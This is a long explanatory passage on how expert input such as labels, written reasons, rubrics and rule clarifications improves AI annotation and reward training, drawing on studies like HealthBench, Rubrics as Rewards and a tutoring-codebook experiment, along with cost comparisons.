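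Following a codebook produces correct labels only if the codebook is correct. The first harassment codebook excluded political criticism of public figures. Labels based on it missed 65 percent of the prompts that the human annotators considered harassment, including 17 requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. All four annotators had labeled 23 of the 26 missed prompts as harassment. Later versions raised F1 against the human labels from 47 to 65, but still missed 48 percent of the prompts that people had flagged.

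Berlin and Swanda's method finds a gap only when models fill it differently. If the nurse mistakenly writes that chest pain lasting a month is never urgent, three models may all apply her rule in the same way and leave a dangerous message in the wrong queue. The clinic would find the mistake only by comparing the labels with something other than the rule, such as a doctor's independent judgment or what happened to the patients. Outsiders cannot check Cisco's codebooks this way because the company has not released them.

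### What revision adds

*Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (Kim, Islamaj and colleagues, 2025) compares guideline revisions by a model with revisions by an expert. The task was to mark every disease name in biomedical abstracts and sort it into one of four categories. The researchers gave GPT-4o either a short prompt or the full guidelines that human annotators had used. They then had a model compare GPT-4o's answers on a few documents with the correct ones and revise the guidelines. In a final version, a human expert revised the guidelines using the model's report on the errors.

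| Instructions | F1 for name and category | F1 for name alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 36 | 57 |
| Original guidelines | 46 | 67 |
| Guidelines revised by a model | 50 | 73 |
| Guidelines revised by an expert | 58 | 71 |

The expert's version was best overall, but only because it sorted the names better; it was slightly worse than the model's version at finding them. F1 rose from 22 with the original guidelines to 51 with the expert's for disease names that describe another noun, as in "APC gene", but fell from 42 to 7 for phrases that name several diseases at once. A ruling that improves results for one category can evidently worsen them for another, so a project should retest every category after each revision.

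Many of GPT-4o's errors were about conventions, not medical facts. For example, it often left out "tumor", which the correct answers include because the medical vocabulary they are based on lists it as a disease name. A doctor who had not read the guidelines might leave it out too.

Newer models gained less from revision. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, repeated the exercise on three sets of biomedical abstracts with three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Adding the original guidelines raised F1 by between 2 and 27 points, depending on the model and the abstracts, while revising them usually added only 1 to 3 more. A model again made the revisions, based on 10 documents that people had already labeled. One new rule was to mark each item in a list of a patient's conditions, such as anemia and a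 rash, unless the item only describes another noun. The rule reduced missed mentions of this kind in the 10 documents from seven to one, but the revised guidelines also led the model to mark phrases it should have left unmarked.

With the newer models, most of the benefit usually came from guidelines that experts had written years earlier for human annotators. But GPT-4o gained slightly more from the expert's revision (12 points) than from the original guidelines (10 points). A project that has guidelines should still put them in the prompt before paying for new rulings, because they are already written.

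### Rubrics as rules for scoring answers

When the clinic's software drafts replies, a label such as "good" or "bad" doesn't show which parts of a reply are right, and a reply can be right about the drug but wrong about the dose. A rubric lists what a good reply should contain and what it must not, and assigns points to each item. Even a rubric for one patient's question is a rule about every reply a model could write to that question, so training can apply it to thousands of drafts, whereas a critique applies to only one.

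The best-known medical example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped develop it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, each worth between −10 and 10 points. In one conversation, an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. In another, it loses 8 points for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria an answer meets, divided by the most points it could earn.

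The nurse could write a rubric for the patient who finished his tablets on Monday. It might give a draft 10 points for telling him to collect more today, 7 for warning him not to stop the drug suddenly and 3 for asking about symptoms, and subtract 8 for advising a double dose. A draft that tells him to collect more today and asks about symptoms would score 13/20, or 0.65. If it also advised a double dose, it would score 5/20, or 0.25.

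GPT-4.1, a language model, decides which criteria an answer meets. In a sample of 3,000 judgments, Agnoli and colleagues found that it agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another. Physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of such judgments, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). Separate criteria also show where answers fall short. When Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results, the summaries earned 54.2 percent of the accuracy points but only 21.6 percent of the completeness points.

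A mistaken criterion does more damage than a mistaken label because it rewards the same bad advice in every answer to the question. *Position* (2026), a paper about medical AI and treatment outcomes, compared the 1,135 criteria in a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with medical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 criteria and contradicted 28. Most of the others were not about medicine or had no counterpart in the guidelines. A language model did most of the checking, and people reviewed its work.

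### Training on rubrics

To train a model on a rubric, the software turns the score into a reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

*r* = Σ *wⱼ cⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*

where *wⱼ* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *cⱼ* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. They phrase warnings positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so that every weight can be positive. In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, which usually worked better. Training then uses GRPO, as the experiments with critiques did.

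Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The rubric results in the table are for the version with a single rating.

| What the model trained on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's rating, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| A judge's rating, by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
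| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics raised the score by 11 points over a judge's unaided rating. Rubrics that a model derived from reference answers were about as good, so a project may be able to ask an expert for one good answer and leave the criteria to a model. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2 percent, close to the result with physicians' rubrics, which weakens Gunjal and colleagues' conclusion that expert guidance is crucial for machine-written rubrics. The test also used physicians' rubrics from the same benchmark, so it measured how well the model had learned to satisfy such checklists, not whether its advice would help patients.

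The low score for copying expert answers resembles a finding in *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) that HealthBench's human-written answers do not score highly on its own rubrics. Physicians evidently ask for more in a rubric than they put into an answer. This is another reason to ask an expert for the standard as well as an example, since an example leaves out whatever the expert did not take the time to do.

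Experts may not need to weight their criteria carefully. In another experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, which used machine-written rubrics, removing the labels that ranked criteria by importance raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 percent. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9 percent. The nurse's time may therefore be better spent adding a few criteria than adjusting the points.

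### Drafting rubrics by machine

Writing a rubric for every question is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Rubricon has a language model write several rubrics, keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's, and then adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. Tkachenko and colleagues used these rubrics and expert-written ones to rank answers from eight language models. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. This was better than the other automatic methods they tried, but the rankings still differed a lot. They recommend that experts always review the drafts, so that experts approve rubrics instead of writing them. Checking a draft is quicker, but the expert also has to notice what is missing from it.

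Another approach is to reuse general rules. In *ClinAlign* (2026), a program finds the health principles relevant to a question and turns them into criteria for that question. A principle can then apply to questions that no physician has seen.

Experts' explanations can also supply the rules. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search engine would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria: whether the rewrite kept the question's meaning, kept its names and numbers, made it more specific, and was well formed. A judge model then scored each new rewrite from 0 to 2 on every criterion, so the experts'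 reasons shaped training on 79,000 questions.

An explanation of one case may not hold as a rule for others. Bansal and colleagues therefore compared the judge's scores with the experts' grades before training. They also combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer. GRPO can learn only when the attempts in a group receive different scores, which happened in 6.5 percent of groups with a pass-or-fail reward and 44 percent with the combined reward. The combined reward improved search results by up to 6.7 percent, but the comparison does not show how much of that gain came from the experts.

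A single total score can also hide which rules the model has learned. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on criteria that experts selected. The model improved most on style, wording and format, but still did not meet some criteria about facts and content. A clinic that trained a model on rubrics would need to track its safety criteria separately, because the model could raise its total score by becoming more polite.

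## One tutoring project that compared three forms of expert input

Most of the experiments described so far tested one kind of answer, and many simulated the expert. In a project by He and colleagues, the same two experts edited proposed rules, answered questions about rules, and labeled cases with written reasons, all to improve the same codebook. Both experts are veteran mathematics teachers with doctorates in the learning sciences. The project studies what human tutors do in online mathematics lessons, using transcripts from three tutoring services.

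The codebook sorts each tutor utterance into one of 30 categories (29 teaching moves and "none"). Several moves are easy to confuse. *Tutor Move Taxonomy* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) defines "restating" as repeating a student's words exactly, "revoicing" as putting them differently, and "giving a hint" as guiding the student without revealing the answer. Each entry has an explanation and four lists of examples: clear cases, cases that barely qualify, near misses, and clear non-examples. In the first version, from January 2026, these lists were often sparse.

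Over the next six months, the experts labeled another 4,032 utterances, settling their disagreements and improving the codebook entries as they went. He and colleagues kept these labels as a test set for comparing each revised codebook with the January version and the experts' own final version from July.

### Finding the cases that models disagree on

Six language models from six companies first applied the January codebook to 6,595 utterances that the experts had not seen. For each utterance, He and colleagues measured the models' disagreement with normalized entropy:

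*D* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* / log₂ *n*

Here *p* is the share of models that chose a given category, the sum covers every category that at least one model chose, and *n* is the number of models. *D* is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when each chooses a different category.

In an invented example, a student writes that she multiplied the numerator by three, and the tutor replies, "So you tripled the top. What should you do to the bottom?" Three models label this reply as revoicing, two as prompting the next step, and one as a hint. The shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the entropy is 1.46 bits. Dividing by log₂ 6, which is 2.58, gives a *D* of 0.56. If five models had chosen one label and the sixth another, *D* would be 0.25.

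A category's score is the average *D* of the utterances that models put in it, with each utterance weighted by the number of models that chose that category for it. Suppose all six models also chose revoicing for a second utterance, where *D* is 0. Revoicing would then score (3 × 0.56 + 6 × 0) / 9, or 0.19. In the real data, revoicing had the highest score, 0.64, and telling a student that an answer is correct had the lowest, 0.19.

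The models came from different companies because this produced more varied answers. In an earlier trial, He and colleagues told models to imitate each expert, based on the experts' doctoral theses, but this changed the labels less than switching models did.

Disagreement predicted difficulty well. With the January codebook, the models' F1 on the test set was 29.5 for the ten categories with the most disagreement and 66.0 for the ten with the least.

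### Editing, answering and labeling

Each expert worked on six categories per method, so each method covered 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did all the rewriting.

For editing, the model read up to 30 disputed utterances per category, along with the six models' choices and reasons, and proposed a new entry. The experts compared it with the old one and accepted, rejected or rewrote each part. For the invented utterance, the model might propose that revoicing still counts when a question follows it.

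For question answering, the model looked for recurring ambiguities and wrote six questions about each category, covering its core, what it requires, what it excludes, its boundary with a similar category, utterances that do several things at once, and edge cases. One question might be how to classify a turn in which the tutor rephrases a student's step and then asks for the next. The experts answered without seeing any transcripts, so their answers were rule clarifications. He and colleagues then tried four ways of using the answers to revise the codebook.

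For labeling, each expert read 60 disputed utterances in context, without seeing the models' choices, and wrote a category and a reason for each. An expert might choose "prompting the next step" because the rephrasing only leads up to the question. The model then used the labels and reasons to revise the entries for the 24 categories the experts had chosen.

The six models applied every codebook to the test set. To combine the six answers, He and colleagues used eight methods, such as majority vote, and averaged the results. The experts rated mental effort from 1 to 7, and the table shows the average of their two ratings.

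| Codebook | Categories open to revision | Accuracy | Minutes per expert | Mental effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January version | – | 53.4% | – | – |
| Model's revision, no expert | 30 | 53.1% | 0 | – |
| Editing, other entries left as they were | 12 | 52.0% | 53 | 5 |
| Editing, other entries revised by the model | 30 | 53.7% | 53 | 5 |
| Answers and disputed utterances | 12 | 55.2% | 179 | 7 |
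| Answers alone | 12 | 56.2% | 179 | 7 |
| Answers and summaries of the ambiguities | 12 | 58.0% | 179 | 7 |
| The same, applied to related categories too | 25 | 60.5% | 179 | 7 |
| Labels with reasons | 24 | 64.9% | 169 | 3.5 |
| Experts' final version | 30 | 57.8% | – | – |

Each of the two experts answered 36 questions, at about 5 minutes per question, and labeled 60 utterances, at about 2.8 minutes per utterance. Editing took nearly 9 minutes per category. Answers averaged 59 words, and reasons for labels averaged 28. One expert was faster at labeling, taking 2.4 minutes per utterance compared with 3.2, while the other was faster at answering questions, taking 3.8 minutes per question compared with 6.2.

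Labels with reasons did best for easy and hard categories alike. The next table shows F1 for three groups of ten categories.

| Codebook | Most disagreement | Middle | Least disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January version | 29.5 | 54.6 | 66.0 |
| Best edited version | 34.6 | 51.7 | 67.8 |
| Best version with answers | 52.6 | 57.0 | 67.4 |
| Labels with reasons | 56.8 | 59.5 | 72.7 |
| Experts' final version | 42.9 | 58.1 | 66.7 |

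Both methods nearly doubled F1 for the hardest categories. Almost two-thirds of labeling's advantage over question answering came from the easiest group, which contains more than half of the test utterances. This may be because an expert labeling a disputed utterance could put it in any category, including a common one that seemed to need no attention, and her reason would then improve that category's entry.

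### Why editing did so little

The edits themselves made almost no difference. Replacing 12 of the model's entries with the experts' edited versions raised accuracy from 53.1 to 53.7 percent, or about 24 of the 4,032 utterances. Putting the same 12 edited entries into the January codebook lowered accuracy from 53.4 to 52.0 percent.

The model's proposals were a poor starting point because they contained no new information from an expert. The model's input showed that others disagreed about whether a rephrasing followed by a question was revoicing, but not which answer the experts would want, so its proposals were guesses. In an earlier trial on 586 utterances, He and colleagues tested three ways of revising the codebook without expert labels, and all three scored lower than the January version.

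Other studies found similar problems when models revised rubrics alone. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five AI judges disagreed most. The judges then agreed more with one another when scoring news summaries, but no more with human experts. Neither kind of agreement clearly improved on medical conversations or everyday dialogue. A model can also replace the intended standard with its own. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had a model review a hand-written rubric for security reports. The model added requirements that were not part of the task, such as advice on fixing each problem, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97 to 6 percent.

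An expert can remove such additions if she notices them, but a plausible draft may influence her judgment. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowd workers, in which people largely adopted the categories a language model suggested and worked no faster than people without suggestions. Experts may be harder to sway. Still, one of the tutoring experts finished editing in 26 minutes, less than a minute for each part of an entry, and changed 223 words, while the other took 81 minutes and changed 1,293.

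Editors also can't easily see whether a change has helped. He, Naphade and Huang (2025), in *Prompting in the Dark*, asked 20 people to write and revise instructions for a model that labeled the sentiment of tweets, without correct labels to check against. After four revisions, the model agreed more with the person's own judgments for nine participants and less for ten. Of the eight people who could see the model's explanations for its labels, only two improved their results, compared with seven of the other twelve. Those who saw explanations also changed their rules less.

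The tutoring project may also have had a simpler problem. In the codebook, the heading "close but not quite" is for utterances that just fail to qualify, and "yes, but almost not" is for those that barely qualify. The prompt that generated the proposals seems to reverse the two, because it told the model to put utterances that most models had placed in the category under the first heading, and utterances that fail on one point under the second. The least accurate of the four versions based on answers used the same instructions. If the experts let misplaced examples through, the codebook would have taught the models the opposite of what its headings meant.

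### What the questions brought out

Answering questions was the hardest work, but the experts also rated it highest for helping them notice distinctions they had not considered. It averaged 7 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for labeling and 5 for editing. One expert, who had helped write the codebook, was "amazed at how deeply the questions made me think".

The questions probably had this effect because they came from parts of the codebook that allowed more than one reading. An expert can label the invented utterance without deciding how to label every case where a tutor rephrases and then asks, because the context may make this one easy. Answering a question about the whole class requires that decision. The six fixed topics also covered points she might not have thought to raise, such as what a category requires as opposed to what is merely typical of it.

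Labeling, however, scored higher than question answering (7 versus 5.5) for letting the experts express distinctions they already knew. This may help explain why it produced the more accurate codebook. The test labels recorded judgments the experts had already made, so a codebook that captured their existing practice would match them well. A distinction that an expert first noticed while answering a question could not have shaped those labels, and might conflict with them.

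These ratings come from only two experts. One gave all three methods a 7 for noticing new distinctions, so the difference between methods on that question comes entirely from the other expert. Both gave question answering the top rating for producing a codebook that would help a model label accurately, and one rated labeling slightly lower. In the results, however, the model was more accurate with the codebook from labeling than with the one from question answering.

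### Labels or reasons

The experts gave a reason with every label, so the study cannot show how much the labels and the reasons each contributed. The revision prompt included an instruction to take rules only from the reasons, which suggests the reasons mattered. But the labels determined which entry each utterance would help revise, and the utterances could serve as new examples.

Labels alone can improve a written standard. In another experiment, Asgari and colleagues gave a model 36 security reports marked only "pass" or "fail", along with the verdicts from its current rubric. The model inferred from the mismatches that advice on fixing problems was optional, and it added a check for real weaknesses that a report had left out. The new rubric caught every test report that omitted a weakness the rubric's author had not anticipated. However, these were artificial reports with planted flaws,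 and the differences between teaching moves may be harder to infer from labels.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared labels with and without reasons, but as examples in a prompt rather than as a way to revise a codebook. The study tested four language models with six solved examples per prompt. On common-sense questions, the models averaged 79.1 percent with labels alone and 77.3 percent when the examples included human explanations. On judging how two sentences relate logically, the averages were 72.4 and 72.6 percent, respectively. Explanations written by another model helped much more on some other tasks, raising accuracy at spotting sarcasm from 58.7 to about 80 percent.

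Reasons may matter more in the tutoring project, where the right answer often depends on conventions that a model can't learn any other way. He and colleagues could test this without taking more of the experts' time by deleting the reasons from the 120 answers and having the model revise the codebook from the labels alone.

### What else differed between the methods

He and colleagues describe their study as comparing whole strategies rather than isolating the form of expert input. For example, the strategies differed in how many categories could be revised. Extending the experts' answers from 12 categories to 25 raised accuracy from 58.0 to 60.5 percent. But the number of categories does not explain the overall ranking, because labeling did better with 24 categories, and the best edited version could change all 30. Editing also covered a different set of 12 categories from the other two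 methods, though the levels of disagreement were similar.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the model used the experts' answers. The same 72 answers produced codebooks with accuracies from 55.2 to 60.5 percent, a wider range than the 4.4 points between the best of them and labeling. Only the prompts for the three most accurate revisions included an instruction to fill empty lists of borderline examples with real utterances that the experts' words had settled, so some of the improvement could come from better examples. He and colleagues also tried only one way of using the labels and reasons, so a better prompt might narrow or widen the gap between the two methods.

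Both experts edited first, answered questions second and labeled last, with one or two weeks between methods. Neither answered questions about a category they later labeled, but a question about one category often mentioned others. One expert wrote that their understanding of the categories grew and the quality of their responses changed as they worked. Answering the questions may therefore have helped the experts with labeling.

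The test also has limits. Each model labeled the test set only once with each codebook, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. About 6 percent of the utterances had more than one correct category, and the scoring counted only the first. The experts did not change settled labels when they revised a rule, which may have lowered their final codebook's score. Because the same two people produced the test labels and guided the revisions, accuracy measures how well a codebook reproduces their judgments. That is useful for their project, but other education experts might categorize some utterances differently.

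The three hours of labeling also came after six months of work on the same task. Each expert estimated having spent about 300 hours on the wider project, so the reasons they wrote drew on distinctions they had already argued out. They had initially disagreed on 336 (41 percent) of the first 825 utterances they labeled. If experts at that stage spent the same three hours explaining disputed cases, many of their reasons would rest on judgments they had not yet agreed on.

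## What each form costs, and how to choose what to ask for

The tutoring experts spent nearly as long answering questions as labeling, so the two methods were easy to compare. Most projects have to choose between kinds of answers that take different amounts of time, come from people paid at different rates, and need different amounts of work before a model can learn from them.

### When a more expensive answer pays

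The cost of one answer is

*c* = *t* × *w* + *s*

where *t* is the time the expert spends on it, *w* is the price of her time, and *s* is the cost of turning the answer into a training signal. The time includes reading the case or the question.

Suppose the nurse's time costs the clinic $60 an hour. A label that takes her thirty seconds costs 50 cents, and *s* is almost zero because the software can train on the label directly. A critique that takes five minutes costs $5, plus the computing time for the revision and her time to check it. A five-minute ruling also costs $5, plus someone's time to put it in the codebook and retest the categories it might affect.

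A more expensive kind of answer saves money only if it reduces the number of answers needed by a larger factor than it raises the cost of each. If highlighting the evidence doubles the time per message, each highlighted message has to replace more than two labels. A five-minute ruling has to replace more than ten labels. The savings also have to cover one-time costs. If an engineer charges $600 to add a highlighting tool to the nurse's screen, highlights have to save more than ten hours of the nurse's time before the clinic saves any money. If the nurse can spare only two hours a week, whatever the pay, the clinic should compare minutes instead of dollars.

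This break-even test works only if enough labels would give the same result, which is not always true. When Tao and Shokri added misleading squares to their drawings, networks trained on labels alone did no better with 1,000 drawings than with 50, so the extra labels were not worth buying at any price.

### How much longer reasons take

Zaidan and colleagues timed two members of their team and two paid students as they annotated film reviews. Each person only labeled one set of 50 reviews, and labeled and highlighted another set.

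| Annotator | Seconds per review, label only | Phrases marked per review | Time with highlighting, as a multiple of label-only time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 62 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Student 2 | 28 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Researcher 1 | 37 | 7 | 1.9 |
| Researcher 2 | 104 | 11 | 2.4 |

The multiples vary widely, but the extra time per phrase varies less, from roughly 5 to 13 seconds across the four people. Student 2 had the highest multiple because they labeled reviews very quickly and marked many phrases.

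Highlighting adds fairly little work because anyone who labels a review has to read it and find some evidence anyway. For the same reason, labeling and highlighting a review together took 4 to 38 percent less time than doing them as separate tasks. A project that wants reasons should therefore ask for them while the expert still has the case in mind.

Zaidan and colleagues consider film reviews close to a worst case, because their main annotator marked eight or nine phrases to support a single yes-or-no verdict. They expect a smaller multiple for tasks such as identifying the people and companies in a news story, where each label takes more work and has fewer reasons to support it.

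A larger study, *Explaining Why* (Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, 2022), found a slightly larger increase in time. In it, 332 crowd workers each labeled ten film reviews, with different instructions and screen designs. Highlighting the evidence took about 2.5 times as long as labeling alone, and highlighting evidence for the opposite verdict as well took about 3.8 times as long. The reviews averaged about 225 words, so labeling alone required little reading. Workers also chose the label on one screen and highlighted the text on the next, so they had to go back over it. Both features may have raised the ratios.

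The design of the screen also affected how long the work took. Workers who could drag the cursor across a phrase typically marked 14 percent of the words. Those who had to click each word marked less than 6 percent and finished significantly faster. The wording of the instructions did not significantly affect the time.

Practice can remove almost all of the extra time it takes to justify a label. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. In one version of the task, they also had to paste in two or three sentences that supported their judgment. Workers who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without. They started much slower, and their times fell more gradually when the task required an excerpt. Only 8 percent of workers reached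 20 tasks, although they supplied about half of the judgments. An expert who answers a few questions a month may never get that fast.

These findings are compatible if the time added by giving a reason depends mainly on how much the expert has to mark and how much of her time goes into reading. Kutlu and colleagues' workers pasted one excerpt per page, whereas Zaidan and colleagues' annotators marked several phrases per review.

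The excerpts also made the verdicts more accurate. The next table combines Kutlu and colleagues' accuracy figures with the times for practiced workers.

| Who judged each page | Total seconds per page | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One person, label only | 27 | 65% |
| One person, with an excerpt | 29 | 80% |
| One person with an excerpt, then one reviewer | 55 | 85% |
| Five people, label only, majority vote | 135 | 84% |
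| Five people, with excerpts, majority vote | 145 | 92% |

One judge and one reviewer matched five judges who gave only labels, in about 40 percent of the time. Kutlu and colleagues didn't use the excerpts when they calculated the 80 percent, so the improvement came just from requiring judges to provide them. They suggest that having to find evidence encourages judges to think and makes it harder to cheat. A conscientious nurse is already careful, so she would probably improve less.

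We can apply the test to Zaidan and colleagues' accuracy results, in which 800 reviews, half of them highlighted, trained a slightly better classifier than 1,600 reviews with labels alone. If highlighting doubles the time spent on a review, the 800 reviews take as long as 1,200 with labels alone, which saves a quarter of the time needed for 1,600. If it takes 2.5 times as long, they match 1,400. The saving disappears at three times, and at Student 2's multiple of 4.5 they would take as long as 2,200.

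### Prices for marked pictures

Tao and Shokri made a similar calculation for pictures. They cite Amazon's prices of 1.2 cents for a crowd worker to label a picture and 3.6 cents to draw a box on it, a task much like marking the region that matters. Marking reduced the number of pictures needed by a factor of at least three, and sometimes ten, so they concluded that buying both labels and marks is cheaper than buying more labels alone.

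At the low end of that range, a threefold reduction, marking raises the total bill by a third. A marked picture still needs a label, so it costs 4.8 cents, four times as much as a label alone. Even if the 3.6 cents covered the label too, the total would only equal the cost of labels alone. The table applies these prices to pairs of training sets that gave similar accuracy.

| Drawings | Labels and marks | Labels only | Cost with marks | Cost with labels only |
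|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes and cats | 50 (75.0% correct) | 500 (75.4%) | $2.40 | $6.00 |
| Foxes and cats | 300 (84.8%) | 1,000 (83.7%) | $14.40 | $12.00 |
| Triangles | 50 (83.9%) | 200 (82.7%) | $2.40 | $2.40 |
| Triangles | 100 (87.4%) | 500 (86.3%) | $4.80 | $6.00 |

Marks saved the most money on the smallest set of foxes and cats and lost money on the larger one. But those prices are for easy pictures, where choosing a label takes a moment and drawing a box takes longer. In expert work, judging often takes longer than marking. If the nurse needs thirty seconds to read and judge a message and ten more to underline a phrase, a highlighted message costs only a third more than a label, so highlights can help much less and still be worth the money.

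A project can also save money by requesting reasons for only some cases. Tao and Shokri used training sets in which one animal made up a tenth of the drawings, and marked only the drawings of that animal. They tested the networks on drawings of the heads alone. With 100 training drawings, marking the ten drawings of the rare animal raised accuracy from 57.3 to 64.2 percent, while marking all 100 raised it to 65.7 percent. At Amazon's prices, the set with ten marks would cost $1.56 and the fully marked set $4.80. With 50 training drawings, marking the rare animal gave only a third of the gain from marking everything.

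For the clinic, this would mean underlining evidence only in urgent messages, since other messages often have nothing to underline. But a tired nurse could then drift toward "not urgent" because it takes less effort. Kutlu and colleagues kept requiring excerpts for irrelevant web pages because dropping the requirement might have tempted workers in the same way. They kept it even though no excerpt can prove that the rest of a page is irrelevant, and some workers just entered "N/A".

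### How expensive a rule question can be

Karamanolakis and colleagues calculated how much effort an answer about a rule could take before their system, INTERVAL, lost its advantage over labels alone. They limited the expert's total effort to the equivalent of 100 labels and let INTERVAL propose one rule for each case the expert labeled. The break-even point, where labels and rule answers together only matched 100 well-chosen labels, depended on the task.

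| Task | Highest price of a rule answer, in labels |
|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 9 |
| Film reviews | 8 |
| YouTube spam | 4 |
| Text-message spam | 4 |
| News topics | 4 |
| Question types | 2 |

The average is 5.2. At the Yelp price, a label and a rule answer together cost as much as ten labels, so the budget covered only ten of each. The simulated expert judged rules almost perfectly, so the limits for a real expert are probably lower. In the tutoring project, a question about a rule took about 1.8 times as long as a label with a written reason, below all six limits. But those experts wrote out their rulings, whereas INTERVAL's simulated expert only had to accept or reject a rule.

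### What people ask, and what they find easy to answer

People learning a task ask mostly about rules. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) showed 12 people videos of four tabletop tasks, such as stacking colored shapes that stood for the layers of a sandwich. The participants could question the experimenter before and while they tried each task. They asked about 41 questions each in 25 minutes, and 81 percent were yes-or-no questions.

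About 82 percent of the questions were about features of the task, such as "Does the way in which I grasp this matter?" Label requests, which asked whether a particular action was right, made up 14 percent, and 4 percent asked for a demonstration. The answer to a feature question applies to every later attempt, so it is close to a rule clarification. The participants did not have to account for the experimenter's time, so their choices show which questions they found useful, but not whether the answers were worth the time they took.

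In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour soda. Simon then asked scripted questions. The table shows the average times in seconds.

| Type of question | Example | Asking | Answering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 14.1 | 3.3 | 17.4 |
| Feature | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 9.6 | 7.2 | 16.7 |
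| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 7.4 | 24.1 | 31.4 |

Ten participants ranked label questions as the easiest to answer, compared with five for feature questions and three for demonstrations, but that difference could be due to chance. Thirteen thought the feature questions were the smartest, a statistically significant result. Each type of question was always paired with the same skill, so the rankings may partly reflect how people felt about pouring cereal or soda.

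Label questions were quick to answer but slow to ask, because Simon had to act out the whole movement while the person watched. Counting both asking and answering, a feature question took no longer than a label question. Several people needed the feature question repeated, which added time; without them, feature answers averaged 4.1 seconds. The nurse's labels also take longer than the answer alone, since she spends most of her thirty seconds reading the message. She has less to read when the question is about a rule, but she has to think more about her answer.

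A quick answer can also leave out information. One participant told Simon "yes" but wrote afterwards that the answer held only for a full box of cereal. The robot never received that condition and would have had to ask another question, or cause a spill, to learn it.

### Choosing the next question

A learning system with a rough estimate of the time or money each answer requires can choose the question with the largest expected improvement per minute or per dollar. In a hypothetical example, the nurse has one two-hour session, and the clinic's software estimates how many mistakes each answer would prevent among its 50,000 messages.

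| Question | Minutes | Mistakes prevented | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does chest pain that has lasted a month count as urgent? | 6 | 120 | 20 |
| Label a message and underline the evidence, where the software relied on an odd word | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Label an uncertain message (first 60) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Is a question about a test result ever urgent? | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Label an uncertain message (after the first 60) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

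The chest-pain question comes first because 300 messages depend on it and the software's labels for all of them are guesses. The software's estimate is about 150 mistakes without a ruling and 30 with one. The six minutes include one for labelling two messages to check whether the software applies the ruling correctly. Next, the nurse labels and underlines the 20 messages in which the software relied on an odd word such as "morning". She then labels 60 messages whose classification is uncertain. After that, labels add less, so the question about test results becomes worth asking. She spends the last 59 minutes labelling 118 more messages.

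In total, the session prevents about 395 mistakes. If the nurse spent all two hours on labels, she could label 240 messages and prevent about 180 mistakes. The type of answer doesn't determine a question's value, since one of the two rulings is near the top of the list and the other is near the bottom. Underlining also has to be selective, because it would double the time spent on an ordinary uncertain message. Labeling and underlining that message would have to prevent more than three mistakes to be better than labeling two messages.

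It is difficult to estimate how much each kind of answer would help. The clinic could try each kind for twenty minutes and measure the improvement, but on a test set of 200 messages, chance could easily hide the difference. Labeling a test set of 400 messages would take the nurse 200 minutes, more than the whole session.

*Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011) lists other factors that affect the choice. The order of questions matters because one answer can make the next question more useful. If a robot learns that the bottle's height doesn't matter when it starts to pour, it can next try a very different height and expect to succeed, which extends the skill faster than another cautious attempt. People also find a follow-up on the same subject easier than a question on a new one, so a learner should avoid switching back and forth.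 Teachers differ too, so a learner should request more demonstrations from someone who gives smooth ones, and ask fewer questions of any type that a particular teacher finds frustrating.

### Robots that decide what to ask, and when

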